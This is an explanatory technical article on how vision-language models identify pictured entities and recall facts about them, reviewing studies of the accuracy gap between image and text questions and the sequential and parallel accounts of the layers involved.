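# Parallel and sequential accounts of visual identification and factual recall in vision-language models

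## How a vision-language model answers a question about a pictured entity

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. Most VLMs connect a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into vectors, to a large language model, called the backbone. A VLM can describe a scene or read a sign, and it can also supply facts that are not in the image, because the backbone stores many facts in its weights.

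A vision-language model (VLM) may recognize the actor Robin Williams in a photograph and correctly answer "Who is the spouse of Robin Williams?", but still fail when shown the photograph and asked "Who is the spouse of the subject in this image?" In *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested several VLMs on pairs of questions like these, using only entities that each model could name from the picture. In some models, accuracy was as much as 18 percentage points lower on the image questions than on the text-only ones.

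To answer the question about the photograph, the model must identify the man as Robin Williams and recall from its weights whom he married. On the sequential account, the model identifies the entity first and recalls facts in the remaining layers. On the parallel account, identification and factual recall overlap across many layers, so the model starts recalling facts about the entity before it has finished identifying it.

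### From the picture to the first answer token

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, introduced LLaVA, the open model on which researchers have done much of the work on this question. Its path from picture to backbone fits in one line:

H_v = W · g(X_v)

Here X_v is the picture and g is the vision encoder. In LLaVA the encoder is CLIP, a network trained to give similar vectors to matching pictures and captions. W is the projector, which converts the encoder's vectors to the size of the backbone's word vectors, and H_v is the resulting sequence of image tokens. W was a single matrix in the original LLaVA, but *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) replaced it with a two-layer network in LLaVA-1.5.

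*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) traces how LLaVA-1.5 processes a picture. The software crops the picture to a square, resizes it and cuts it into 576 patches. The encoder produces one vector per patch, and the projector converts each vector into an image token. The backbone looks up a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the question. It then processes the image tokens and the question's vectors as one sequence, with the image tokens first.

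The projector's image tokens are the same size as word vectors, but Neo and colleagues note that they have no meaning when decoded through the backbone's vocabulary. Nothing at the input to the first layer corresponds to "Robin" or "Williams".

The backbone is a stack of identical layers, and each layer updates the vector at every position in two ways. Attention brings in information from other positions. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, then transforms the vector at one position without looking at the others. If h(i, l) is the vector at position i after layer l, then

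h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

where a is what attention adds and m is what the MLP adds. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the first token of the answer comes from there.

In these models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. When the picture comes before the question, the question therefore cannot affect how the model processes the image tokens at any layer. The word "spouse" can affect only the question positions, so the model can combine this man with that relation only there, after attention has carried information over from the image tokens.

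The number of layers is fixed. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) gives 24 layers for the encoder and 32 for the backbone in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. Within a single pass, each layer works on the output of the one below, so information moves only upwards. If the man's identity first becomes usable at the question positions after layer 18, 14 layers are left to find his wife, and the MLPs of layers 1 to 18 cannot be run again at those positions with the new information. Cohen and colleagues call what is left the "remaining compute". A text question does not have this problem because the name is available from the first layer.

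The limit applies only to steps that must happen in sequence. Other work can happen in parallel, and every question position can draw on the image tokens from the first layer onwards. The parallel and sequential accounts differ on how much the model makes use of this. The limit also covers only the computation before the first answer token, because the model produces each later token with a new pass through the layers, starting from the first, with the text written so far as input.

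Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages, keeping the encoder frozen throughout. They first adjusted W alone, on 595,000 picture-caption pairs, and then W and the backbone together, on 158,000 examples of conversation, description and reasoning about pictures. These datasets are tiny compared with the text that a language model learns from, so nearly everything LLaVA can report about Williams's marriages must come from sentences in which his name appears as text.

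### Adapter-based, cross-attention and natively multimodal models

LLaVA is an adapter-based model, in which a small trained module connects a ready-made encoder to a ready-made language model and the picture enters as extra tokens in the input. The approach still works at the largest scales. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) trained a projector of 50 million parameters to feed pictures to GLM-5.2, a text-only model of 743 billion parameters whose weights they left unchanged. The combined system scored 56.8% with the pictures and 42.3% without them on MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level questions with images.

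Cross-attention models bring in the picture through extra attention layers, which the text positions use to look up the picture's vectors. *Flamingo* (2022) places these layers between the blocks of a frozen language model, with one before every seventh block in the largest version. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) puts one after every fourth self-attention layer, which adds about 100 billion parameters to the 405-billion-parameter model. The text sequence contains no image tokens, so the backbone's own MLPs never operate on the picture's vectors. Experiments that swap or freeze image tokens inside the backbone would therefore need changes to work with this design.

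A natively multimodal model differs in how it was trained. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (Liew, Suzuki and Tokui, 2026) distinguishes late fusion, in which developers add pictures to a language model already trained on text, from early fusion, or native pre-training, in which pictures and text are mixed from the first training step. A natively trained model can still have an encoder, and the paper's own experiments use a pre-trained one. Researchers commonly class Gemma 3 as native, but *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes it as a text decoder with a separate 27-layer vision encoder, the same basic layout as LLaVA. According to *MoMa* (2024), Chameleon instead turns a picture of 512 by 512 pixels into 1,024 discrete tokens from a fixed set of 8,192, and a single transformer learns to predict both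 these and the text tokens.

The labels "adapter-based" and "native" are not settled. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) sorts 14 VLMs into eight adapter-based models, including Qwen2.5-VL, five native ones and one with cross-attention. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) counts Qwen2.5-VL as native. The model has an encoder, an adapter and a backbone that started out as a text model, but it also went through multimodal training on more than 4 trillion tokens. Whether it counts as native depends on whether one classifies it by its parts or its training. The training may well matter more for the timing of identification, since it determines how early the backbone can use an image token.

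### How text-only models recall a fact

Both accounts borrow their idea of factual recall from research on text-only models. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked which internal states matter when a model completes a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, uses three runs:

1. In the clean run the model reads the sentence normally, and the researchers store every internal state.
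2. In the corrupted run they add random noise to the vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run they keep the noise but put back one clean state, at one position and one layer, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the output of the MLPs at that token had an effect that peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Restoring states in the top layers at the last token of the sentence also had a strong effect, as expected just before the output, and attention mattered more there. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers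 receive a representation of the subject and output stored properties of it, which attention in higher layers then copies to the end of the sentence.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced the order of the steps in factual recall in GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J. Their example is the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple".

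The early layers first add general information about the subject (Beats Music, for example) at its last token. Geva and colleagues measured this by decoding the vector at that token into vocabulary tokens and counting how many of the 50 highest-ranked tokens occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject. This share rises through the layers to nearly half. For "Iron Man", the list includes "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs at that token cut the share by about 88% in GPT-2, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%. The MLPs therefore add most of this information, before the model has identified the property needed to complete the sentence.

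Next, information about the relation ("is owned by") reaches the last position. Blocking the last position from attending to the non-subject words reduced the probability of the answer by 35 to 45%. This effect peaked in earlier layers than the effect of blocking attention to the subject.

Attention at the last position then extracts the attribute that fits the relation. Blocking the path from the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 queries, the final answer was already the top-ranked token in attention's contribution to the last position in at least one layer, compared with 31.3% for the MLPs. Attention does more than copy the top-ranked attribute from the subject's vector, since the right attribute ranked only about thousandth there on average.

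It is less certain where the model stores facts. Meng and colleagues located them in the middle-layer MLPs, while Geva and colleagues found much of the enrichment in lower layers and some subject-attribute pairs in the weights of the attention heads. Meng and colleagues also showed that they could rewrite a fact by editing a single middle-layer MLP, but a successful edit is weak evidence of where a fact is stored. Hase and others, cited by Geva and colleagues, found that edits could succeed at layers where tracing had not placed the fact.

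The pattern may also vary between model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, ran similar tests on 17 models. Early MLPs were prominent in the GPT and LLaMA models, but early attention contributed more in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. The four models they treat in most detail have 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, and two of their tests disagreed on the Qwen models, where restoring early attention had a large effect but severing it had almost none. LLaVA's backbone, Vicuna, belongs to the LLaMA family, so the early-MLP account is a reasonable starting point for LLaVA, but it is more of an assumption for VLMs with a Qwen backbone.

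A picture fits this scheme awkwardly because it has no last subject token at which enrichment could begin, only several hundred image tokens that match no word. The image tokens over an object are a partial analogue of the subject tokens. When Neo and colleagues replaced the tokens over a small object and its immediate surroundings, about 33 of the 576, with an average token, LLaVA-1.5 no longer mentioned the object in 72% of the cases where its description had included it. They also found that information about the object passes to the last position in the middle to late layers, much as subject information does in text. But their task required the model only to name everyday objects, without retrieving any facts about them, so it does not show where the enrichment of a pictured entity takes place.

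### Patching, knockout and probing

In activation patching, researchers replace internal states in one run with states from another run or another layer, and check whether the output changes. Meng and colleagues' restored run is an example, and Cohen and colleagues patch the image tokens of one entity into a run on a picture of another. A change in the output shows that the patched states carry information that later layers use, but not that the information first arose at that layer. If the output doesn't change, the information may still be present but have already reached the other positions.

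Attention knockout prevents chosen positions from attending to others in chosen layers by setting the corresponding attention scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. If the answer gets worse, the model needed the direct connection between those positions in those layers. Geva and colleagues block a range of layers at once because information can pass between the positions in layers before the block. The method shows where information travels but provides little evidence about what that information contains.

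A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal states at one layer, for instance to tell which entity the picture shows. High accuracy means that the information is present in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it. Low accuracy may only mean that the information is in a form a linear classifier cannot detect.

Lee and colleagues' work on GLM-5.2, which has 78 layers, shows how much the findings depend on the method of measurement. They gave the model a picture of a dog on grass and decoded the image tokens at each layer through the output vocabulary (the logit lens). The word "dog" began to rank first on the dog's patches only in the middle layers. With a different decoder, which accounts for what the remaining layers will do to each vector, "dog" was readable from layer 12. A linear probe on the projector's output, before the first layer of the backbone,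 could already separate object from background with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 78 layers together raised that score by at most 0.03. Someone using only the logit lens would have concluded that the backbone needs half its depth to recognise a dog. However, telling a dog from grass is much easier than telling Robin Williams from other actors, so the early result for the dog may not hold for named people.

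## How much accuracy is lost when the entity is shown instead of named

The visual-textual gap is the drop in a model's factual accuracy when a question shows an entity the model recognises in a picture (a visual reference) instead of naming it (a textual reference). Published estimates range from no drop to a loss of more than half the model's accuracy. Much of this variation comes from how researchers choose the questions and what they compare the image score with.

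A model can get a question about a picture wrong because it does not recognise the entity, does not know the fact, or fails to connect the two. The gap should count only failures to connect, so researchers first have to rule out recognition failures, which are common even in recent models. Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, traced 76.3% of the errors made by four reasoning models to mistaking the pictured entity for another.

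### PopVQA: the same model with and without the name

Cohen and colleagues built the PopVQA dataset to test recognition separately from recall. It contains 15,395 pairs of an entity and an image from Wikidata, a public database of facts. About 64% of the entities are celebrities, 18% landmarks, 15% paintings and 4% brand logos. The researchers chose entities with many page views, which models are more likely to recognise. They turned Wikidata facts into at least two questions per entity, and dropped questions that anyone could answer by looking at the image, such as a person's eye colour.

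Cohen and colleagues scored each model only on the entities it could name from the picture. They calculated accuracy for each entity and then averaged over entities.

| Model | Entities recognised | Accuracy from name | Accuracy from picture | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 925 | 45.3% | 27.6% | 17.7 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B with CLIP | 844 | 37.8% | 21.6% | 16.3 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B with SigLIP | 660 | 37.7% | 20.1% | 17.6 |
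| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 1,286 | 65.6% | 53.4% | 12.1 |
| Qwen2-VL | 3,143 | 47.6% | 43.3% | 4.3 |

LLaVA-MORE combines a Llama 3.1 backbone with either CLIP or SigLIP, a similar encoder. The accuracy gap is statistically significant in all five models. Cohen and colleagues attribute the smaller gap in LLaVA-1.6-34B to its greater depth, and the smaller gap in Qwen2-VL to newer training methods, which also update the vision encoder. Both explanations are plausible, but neither can be confirmed from the table because the models differ in size, backbone and training data at once.

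The recognition filter also leaves each model with a different set of entities. LLaVA-1.5-7B recognised 6% of PopVQA and Qwen2-VL 20%. LLaVA-1.5-7B named more logos (343) than celebrities (294), although the dataset has about 17 times as many celebrities. Logos often contain the brand's name, so the model may simply have read it. Even so, its gap for logos is nearly as wide as for the other types:

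| Gap in points | Brand logos | Celebrities | Landmarks | Paintings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 16.2 | 20.1 | 22.2 | 17.1 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B with CLIP | 13.6 | 10.1 | 23.6 | 16.5 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B with SigLIP | 23.7 | 15.3 | 20.0 | 9.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 8.3 | 17.9 | 12.2 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | 4.9 | 12.5 | 1.5 | −16.8 |

No entity type is hardest for every model. Oddly, Qwen2-VL answered 44.5% of questions about paintings correctly from the picture and only 27.6% from the title. Cohen and colleagues think the picture allowed better guesses. A painting's style, for example, can narrow down the period and the artist even for someone who doesn't know the work. Without the paintings, Qwen2-VL's overall gap rises from 4.3 to about 7 points.

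### Hints in the picture, the name and the question

Photographs of people also contain hints. If a footballer is wearing the French national team's shirt, a model can guess that he speaks French without knowing who he is. Cohen and colleagues found that accuracy rose for some entities when the picture offered such hints. Hints can also mislead a model, which may mistake a fan in a team shirt for a player. The gap therefore understates the difficulty of recalling facts from a picture when hints help, and overstates it when they mislead. Cohen and colleagues did not measure the net effect.

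Names can contain hints about the answer. A surname often suggests a nationality, and "Gateway of India" includes the country's name. A model can therefore answer correctly from a name without recalling a fact about the entity.

A third source of guesses is the wording of the question. Researchers can detect these guesses by asking about "the subject of this image" while showing a blank image. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) used this test on a sample of 6,300 PopVQA questions with four newer open models. Removing every question that any model answered correctly from the blank image, along with yes/no and either-or questions, left 4,863. The test can't detect guesses based on the team shirt, which would require a control picture of a different person wearing the same shirt.

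### Keeping only the facts a model knows

Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025) report a much wider gap in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* They tested seven VLMs: three versions of LLaVA, two of InstructBLIP (which leaves its language model frozen), GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The pictures came from collections of everyday objects and animals, dishes, landmarks and handwritten digits. The digit questions were sums, such as "5 + 17 =", with "the digit in the image" replacing the 5 in the visual version. The other questions asked for general knowledge, such as which Hindu festival people associate with snakes.

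For each model, Ashok and colleagues kept a question only if the model

1. identified the entity in the picture,
2. answered correctly when it had both the picture and the name, and
3. failed when it had neither, with a blank or random image in place of the picture.

The models answered 84.70% of the questions correctly on average when given the entity's name and an uninformative image, and 42.05% when given its real picture without the name.

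The text score is high largely because the researchers used only questions that the model had already answered correctly with the name and the picture, and the text condition changes only the picture. The 84.70% is therefore a poor measure of how many facts these models know. The image score is more informative because it is roughly the share of known facts that a model can still retrieve from the picture alone.

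The same selection would widen the gap on PopVQA. Suppose a model answers 45 of 100 questions correctly from names and 28 from pictures, a gap of 17 points, which is close to LLaVA-1.5-7B's result. If researchers keep only the 45 questions it answered correctly from names, its text accuracy becomes 100% and its image accuracy is at most 28 out of 45, or 62%, so the gap grows to at least 38 points. The gap is even wider if the model answered some of the 28 correctly from pictures but not from names, because the selection removes those questions. Removing guessable questions also widens the gap, because a model that can guess the answer from the wording gets it right whatever the picture shows.

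PopVQA therefore estimates how much accuracy a model loses over all questions about entities it recognises, including questions about facts it never learned. Ashok and colleagues estimate how often a fact that the model does know is out of reach from the picture. The results look more alike as proportions. LLaVA-1.5-7B loses 39% of its text accuracy on PopVQA, and the seven models of Ashok and colleagues lose 50% of theirs on average. (The paper puts the decline at 58.95%, apparently counting from a perfect score, but 100 minus 42.05 is 57.95.)

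The average also covers very different tasks. The widest gap is on the digits, where accuracy falls from 98.66% to 31.28%, but those questions only require reading a digit and adding or multiplying, not recalling facts about an entity. This result suggests that models have trouble using information from an image in a further step even when that step is not factual recall. The objects and dishes are categories, such as "snake" or "baklava", and only the landmarks resemble the individual people and places in PopVQA.

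### Comparing a model with its original backbone

Venhoff and colleagues used a different baseline. They had GPT-4.1 write 15,000 questions about entities in Wikipedia images, then tested each VLM until it had answered 1,000, discarding questions where it misidentified the entity. For VLMs built from an existing language model, they gave that original model the same questions with the entity named. Eleven of the 14 VLMs scored lower with images than the text baseline did.

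| VLM | Type | Text baseline | VLM from picture | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | Adapter-based | 41% | 23% | 43.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | Adapter-based | 41% | 24% | 41.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Adapter-based | 30% | 19% | 36.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Adapter-based | 44% | 28% | 36.4% |
| Pixtral Large (124B) | Adapter-based | 68% | 56% | 17.6% |
| Pixtral 12B | Adapter-based | 41% | 36% | 12.2% |
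| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Adapter-based | 30% | 28% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Adapter-based | 49% | 53% | 8.2% gain |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | Cross-attention | 36% | 31% | 13.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Native | 75% | 71% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4o | Native | 77% | 73% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Native | 66% | 63% | 4.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Native | 46% | 46% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Native | 40% | 40% | 0% |

The drops in the last column are relative to the text baseline. LLaVA-MORE falls from 41% to 23%, a loss of 18 percentage points, or 43.9% of its baseline. LLaVA-1.5-7B loses 11 points and Pixtral Large loses 12, but the relative drop is twice as large for LLaVA-1.5-7B because its baseline is much lower.

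The LLaVA models lose by far the most accuracy, while the native models lose little or none. The adapter-based Qwen2.5-VL models do about as well as the native ones, so the type of architecture does not fully explain the difference. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5-VL does well because of its very large amount of multimodal training. Pixtral Large has ten times as many parameters as Pixtral 12B but a larger drop, so size alone does not prevent the loss either.

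Small differences in the table may be due to chance. With 1,000 questions, a score of 40% has a margin of error of about 3 points, so Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 2-point drop is weak evidence of a loss. Scores are also hard to compare between rows. Llama 3.1 8B, the baseline for both LLaVA-MORE and Llama 3.2 Vision, scores 41% in one row and 36% in the other, probably because the two VLMs recognised different entities, so the questions differed.

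Comparing a VLM with its original backbone also mixes two possible causes of lower accuracy. The VLM may have trouble recalling a fact from a picture, or it may have lost the fact during multimodal training, in which case it would fail even with the name. LLaVA's training changes the backbone's weights, so it could cause this kind of loss. Training can also add knowledge, which might explain why Qwen2.5-VL-72B scores higher than its backbone. PopVQA and the benchmark of Ashok and colleagues avoid the problem by testing the same VLM with and without the name.

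Venhoff and colleagues compare LLaVA-1.5 with the chat version of Llama 2, but LLaVA-1.5's backbone is Vicuna, a different fine-tuned version of Llama 2. They also list no separate backbone for the five native models, so the text scores for these presumably come from giving the same model the entity's name. If so, forgetting could widen the gap for the adapter-based models but not for the native ones, and part of the contrast between the two groups would come from the design of the test.

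Forgetting does not seem to be the main cause, at least for LLaVA. If it were a large part of the problem, the losses should be clearly larger when measured against the separate language models than when each model is compared with itself. On PopVQA, which compares each model with itself, LLaVA-1.5-7B loses 39% of its text accuracy and the two versions of LLaVA-MORE lose 43% and 47%. Against the separate language models, the losses are 37% and 44%. The benchmarks use different questions, so this is only a rough check.

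The results for GPT-4o are harder to reconcile. Venhoff and colleagues found that accuracy dropped from 77% to 73%, while Ashok and colleagues report that it fell by more than half for every model they tested. Selecting for known facts cannot explain the whole difference. If a model answers 77 of 100 questions correctly from names and 73 from pictures, it must answer at least 50 correctly both ways, so its image accuracy on the 77 known facts is at least 65%. The rest of the difference must come from the questions, the removal of guessable ones, or the scoring, which Ashok and colleagues did by string matching.

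### Measurements from 2026

Some benchmarks from 2026 test newer models' knowledge of entities or categories but do not exclude cases that a model fails to recognise. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,090 cultural concepts, such as regional dishes and musical instruments. The text version of a question might name the nadaswaram, while the visual version includes a picture and refers to "this wind instrument". From the text version to the visual one, GPT-5.2's score fell from 67.7 to 40.2 out of 100, Gemma 3 27B's from 52.2 to 33.7, and Qwen3-VL-32B's from 47.1 to 28.1.

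These losses include many cases where the model failed to recognize the entity. GPT-5.2 scored only 44.6 when it had to identify the concepts from pictures. Excluding misidentified entities can make a large difference. Gemma 3 27B lost 18.5 points here but nothing in Venhoff and colleagues' test, which excluded them. The benchmark is also somewhat biased against GPT-5.2, because Nikandrou and colleagues removed the questions that GPT-5.2 could answer without an image.

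In *GraphSeer*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B on relations such as which team a pictured player belongs to. On two sets of 500 questions, it answered 6% and 11% correctly from the photo, and 8% and 14% when the question named the entity. All the scores are low, partly because the researchers accepted only particular answers held out of a database. The losses of 2 and 3 points are between a fifth and a quarter of the accuracy with named entities. These losses again include failures of recognition, since the model could name only 35% and 47% of the entities.

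Other benchmarks measure a broader difference between images and text. *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) takes multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic subjects, and replaces words such as "cards" and "gas tank" with generated pictures. The benchmark has 1,516 questions, with an average of between four and five pictures each. The researchers kept a question only if Gemini 2.0 Flash answered it correctly from the text, failed when they deleted the replaced words, and succeeded again when captions stood in for the pictures.

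All 42 models that Hua and colleagues tested were less accurate when shown a picture of the entity than when given its name. The loss ranged from 4.2 to 47.4 points and averaged 19.6. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 98.4% to 92.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro from 97.6% to 91.4%, and GPT-5.2 from 97.2% to 88.7%. The average loss was 10.1 points for models trained to reason before answering and 25.5 for the rest.

In a control experiment on nine of the models, adding blank white images to the original text questions changed accuracy by at most 1 point, so longer input is not the cause of the loss. In a second control on the same models, replacing each word with a picture of the written word lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 7 points for seven of them, much less than a picture of the thing itself did. For those seven models, most of the loss comes from working out what a natural image depicts. Two people choosing the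 right concept for each picture from four options got 92% and 89% correct, so some of the loss may also come from unclear pictures.

These results do not measure factual recall about a recognised entity. The pictures mostly show ordinary things, the questions may require calculation or legal reasoning, and the test does not check whether each model recognised the pictures. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) is even less related to entity knowledge, because it shows the question's text as an image, so the model only has to read it. Losses there range from 0.3 to 31 points, and Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B loses 15.9.

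TokenSwap provides some evidence that training can narrow the broader difference between images and text. Hua and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2-VL-7B on about 117,000 examples in which pictures replaced some of the words, and another copy on the same examples as plain text. Before this training, the loss from using pictures was 23.2 points. It fell to 16.7 in the copy trained with pictures and rose to 26.8 in the copy trained on text alone.

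## The sequential account: identification first, recall in the layers that remain

On the sequential account, a VLM fails the question about the photograph because it identifies the person too late. Cohen and colleagues argue that the model can do each of the two steps, or "hops", separately (identifying the person and recalling the fact), so the photograph does not make the question inherently harder. They suggest that identification may finish just after the middle layers, which leaves only a few late layers for recalling the fact.

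Their patching experiments fit this timing, since the image tokens determine which entity LLaVA names until past the middle of the backbone. When asked for the spouse, parent, sibling or child of the person in the picture, the models also commonly answered with that person's own name. Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that the identity reached the question positions with too little computation left to use it. They don't report how often this happened, and the mistake could also come from LLaVA's training, which includes many picture-description tasks where naming the person is often a good answer.

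### A condition for success

Suppose that the backbone has L layers, that identification is complete at layer t, and that recalling a particular fact takes r further layers. The model can answer correctly only if

t + r ≤ L

If L = 32 and t = 20, then 12 layers remain. The table applies the condition to three facts about Robin Williams, using invented values of r.

| Fact | r (invented) | t + r from the name (t = 0) | t + r from the picture (t = 20) |
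|---|---|---|---|
| Profession | 6 | 6 | 26 |
| Birthplace | 12 | 12 | 32 |
| Spouse | 15 | 15 | 35 (fails) |

The model can recall all three facts when given Williams's name, but it cannot recall the spouse when given the picture. It could recall the spouse as well if it identified Williams from the picture at layer 17, three layers earlier than it does.

In general, the model loses the facts for which r is more than L − t but no more than L. If F(x) is the share of facts that need at most x layers, then

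gap = F(L) − F(L − t)

The gap therefore depends on both how many layers recall needs and how late the model identifies the subject. If every fact needed only five layers, a model could identify Williams at layer 20 and have no gap. With t = 20, the condition would explain all of LLaVA-1.5-7B's loss on PopVQA only if about 39% of the facts the model can recall from names needed more than the 12 layers that remain.

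The condition relies on two simplifying assumptions. The first is that no recall happens before layer t, which the parallel account denies. The second is that the layers are interchangeable, so recalling the spouse takes 15 layers no matter which layer the model starts from.

### Two-step questions in text-only models

The idea that a model can identify an intermediate entity too late comes from research on text. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model must identify the performer as John Lennon, whom the prompt never names, and then recall that his wife was Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, the equivalent of the man in the photograph.

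Biran and colleagues built 82,020 such prompts from Wikidata and tested six models. They removed prompts that a model could complete correctly without "Imagine" or without "the performer of", because those answers might be guesses. For each model they then collected 202 to 595 failures in which the model knew both facts separately but could not combine them.

The researchers used a method called Patchscopes to find out when the model identifies Lennon. They took the vector at the last token of "Imagine" after a given layer and inserted it into a different prompt, replacing a placeholder. That prompt lists Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung with a short description of each, which leads the model to name and describe whatever entity the inserted vector represents. If the model writes about John Lennon, the vector already contained his identity.

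The bridge entity was readable in this way in 41 to 78% of cases, and it almost always first appeared in the early layers. The final answer became readable later, at the last token of the prompt. When the 40-layer Llama 2 13B completed the prompt correctly, the bridge entity appeared on average at layer 8 and the answer at layer 17. Information passed between the two positions mostly in the middle layers. Biran and colleagues concluded that the model takes the two steps in sequence.

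These results do not settle how many layers recall takes (r). In Llama 2 13B, the answer became readable about 9 layers after the bridge entity, but the MLPs began to promote it as the output only around layer 33, 16 layers later. The 12 layers left after late identification in a 32-layer VLM are enough if recall takes 9 layers, but far too few if it takes 25. The successful cases may also over-represent facts that take few layers to recall.

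### Back-patching

Biran and colleagues invented back-patching to test whether failed prompts would succeed if the model could use its earlier layers again. It has three steps:

1. Run the prompt and record the vector at one position after a later layer, called the source layer.
2. Run the same prompt again, but replace the vector at that position in an earlier layer, the target layer, with the recorded one.
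3. Let the model continue from there and generate an answer.

A vector moved from layer 20 to layer 5 goes through layers 6 to 20 a second time. The method adds no parameters and needs no training. Biran and colleagues tried it at the last token of the first step ("Imagine") and at the last token of the whole prompt.

| Model | Layers | Bridge entity first readable, correct cases | Bridge entity first readable, failures | Failures repaired, patch at "Imagine" | Failures repaired, patch at last token |
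|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

Back-patching repaired between 32% and 66% of the failures. These figures are upper limits, because a failure counts as repaired if any combination of source and target layer produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 combinations, so some of the repairs may be due to chance. Biran and colleagues present back-patching as a tool for analysis, since nobody knows in advance which combination will work for a given prompt.

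The timing of the bridge entity is weaker evidence. If models fail because they identify the bridge entity too late, it should appear in later layers when they fail than when they answer correctly. It did in four of the six models, but the difference was two layers or more only in Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, later applied back-patching to pictures, moving the vectors of all the image tokens at once. Across five tasks and three VLMs, this closed about 32% of the accuracy gap between pictures and text. But on factual questions about people and landmarks, accuracy rose by only 0.3 to 2.4 percentage points, even with the best choice of layers. They suggest that identifying an entity may need more processing at the question positions, which their method does not patch.

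### Longer chains and newer models

The order of steps does not hold for every question. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Patchscopes to test GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions of two, three and four steps. On the four-step questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, the final answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. They argue that the wording of a long question can cue the answer without the model working through every entity in between. On two-step questions the usual order held, with the bridge entity at layer 4.6 and the answer at layer 10.1. The finding only slightly weakens the sequential account of VLMs, because a question about a photograph has two steps and a phrase like "the spouse of the subject in this image" offers few hints about the answer.

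Newer models are also much better at two-step questions in text. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died, and required an immediate answer without written reasoning. GPT-4 answered 9.7% correctly and Gemini 3 Pro answered 46%. Gemini's reasoning cannot be switched off, so Greenblatt used a workaround to suppress it. Greenblatt estimated a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated the scores.

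Gemini's score rose to 60% when a meaningless count from 1 to 300 followed the question. The count adds token positions but no layers, so under the condition t + r ≤ L it should help only if the extra positions let the model finish a step in fewer layers. Gemini's accuracy with the count fell to 34% on three-step questions, and every model was at or near chance on four-step questions. A limit on depth would produce such a decline, but each added step is also another chance to make a mistake.

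### Too few layers, or the wrong layers

Biran and colleagues suggest that the failures may occur because the model runs out of layers, or because it has to rely on upper layers that do not contain the fact it needs. These explanations lead to different predictions, though researchers often merge them.

On the too-few-layers version, recall could happen in any layers, but too few remain after identification. Cohen and colleagues' idea of "remaining compute" fits this version, and the condition t + r ≤ L expresses it.

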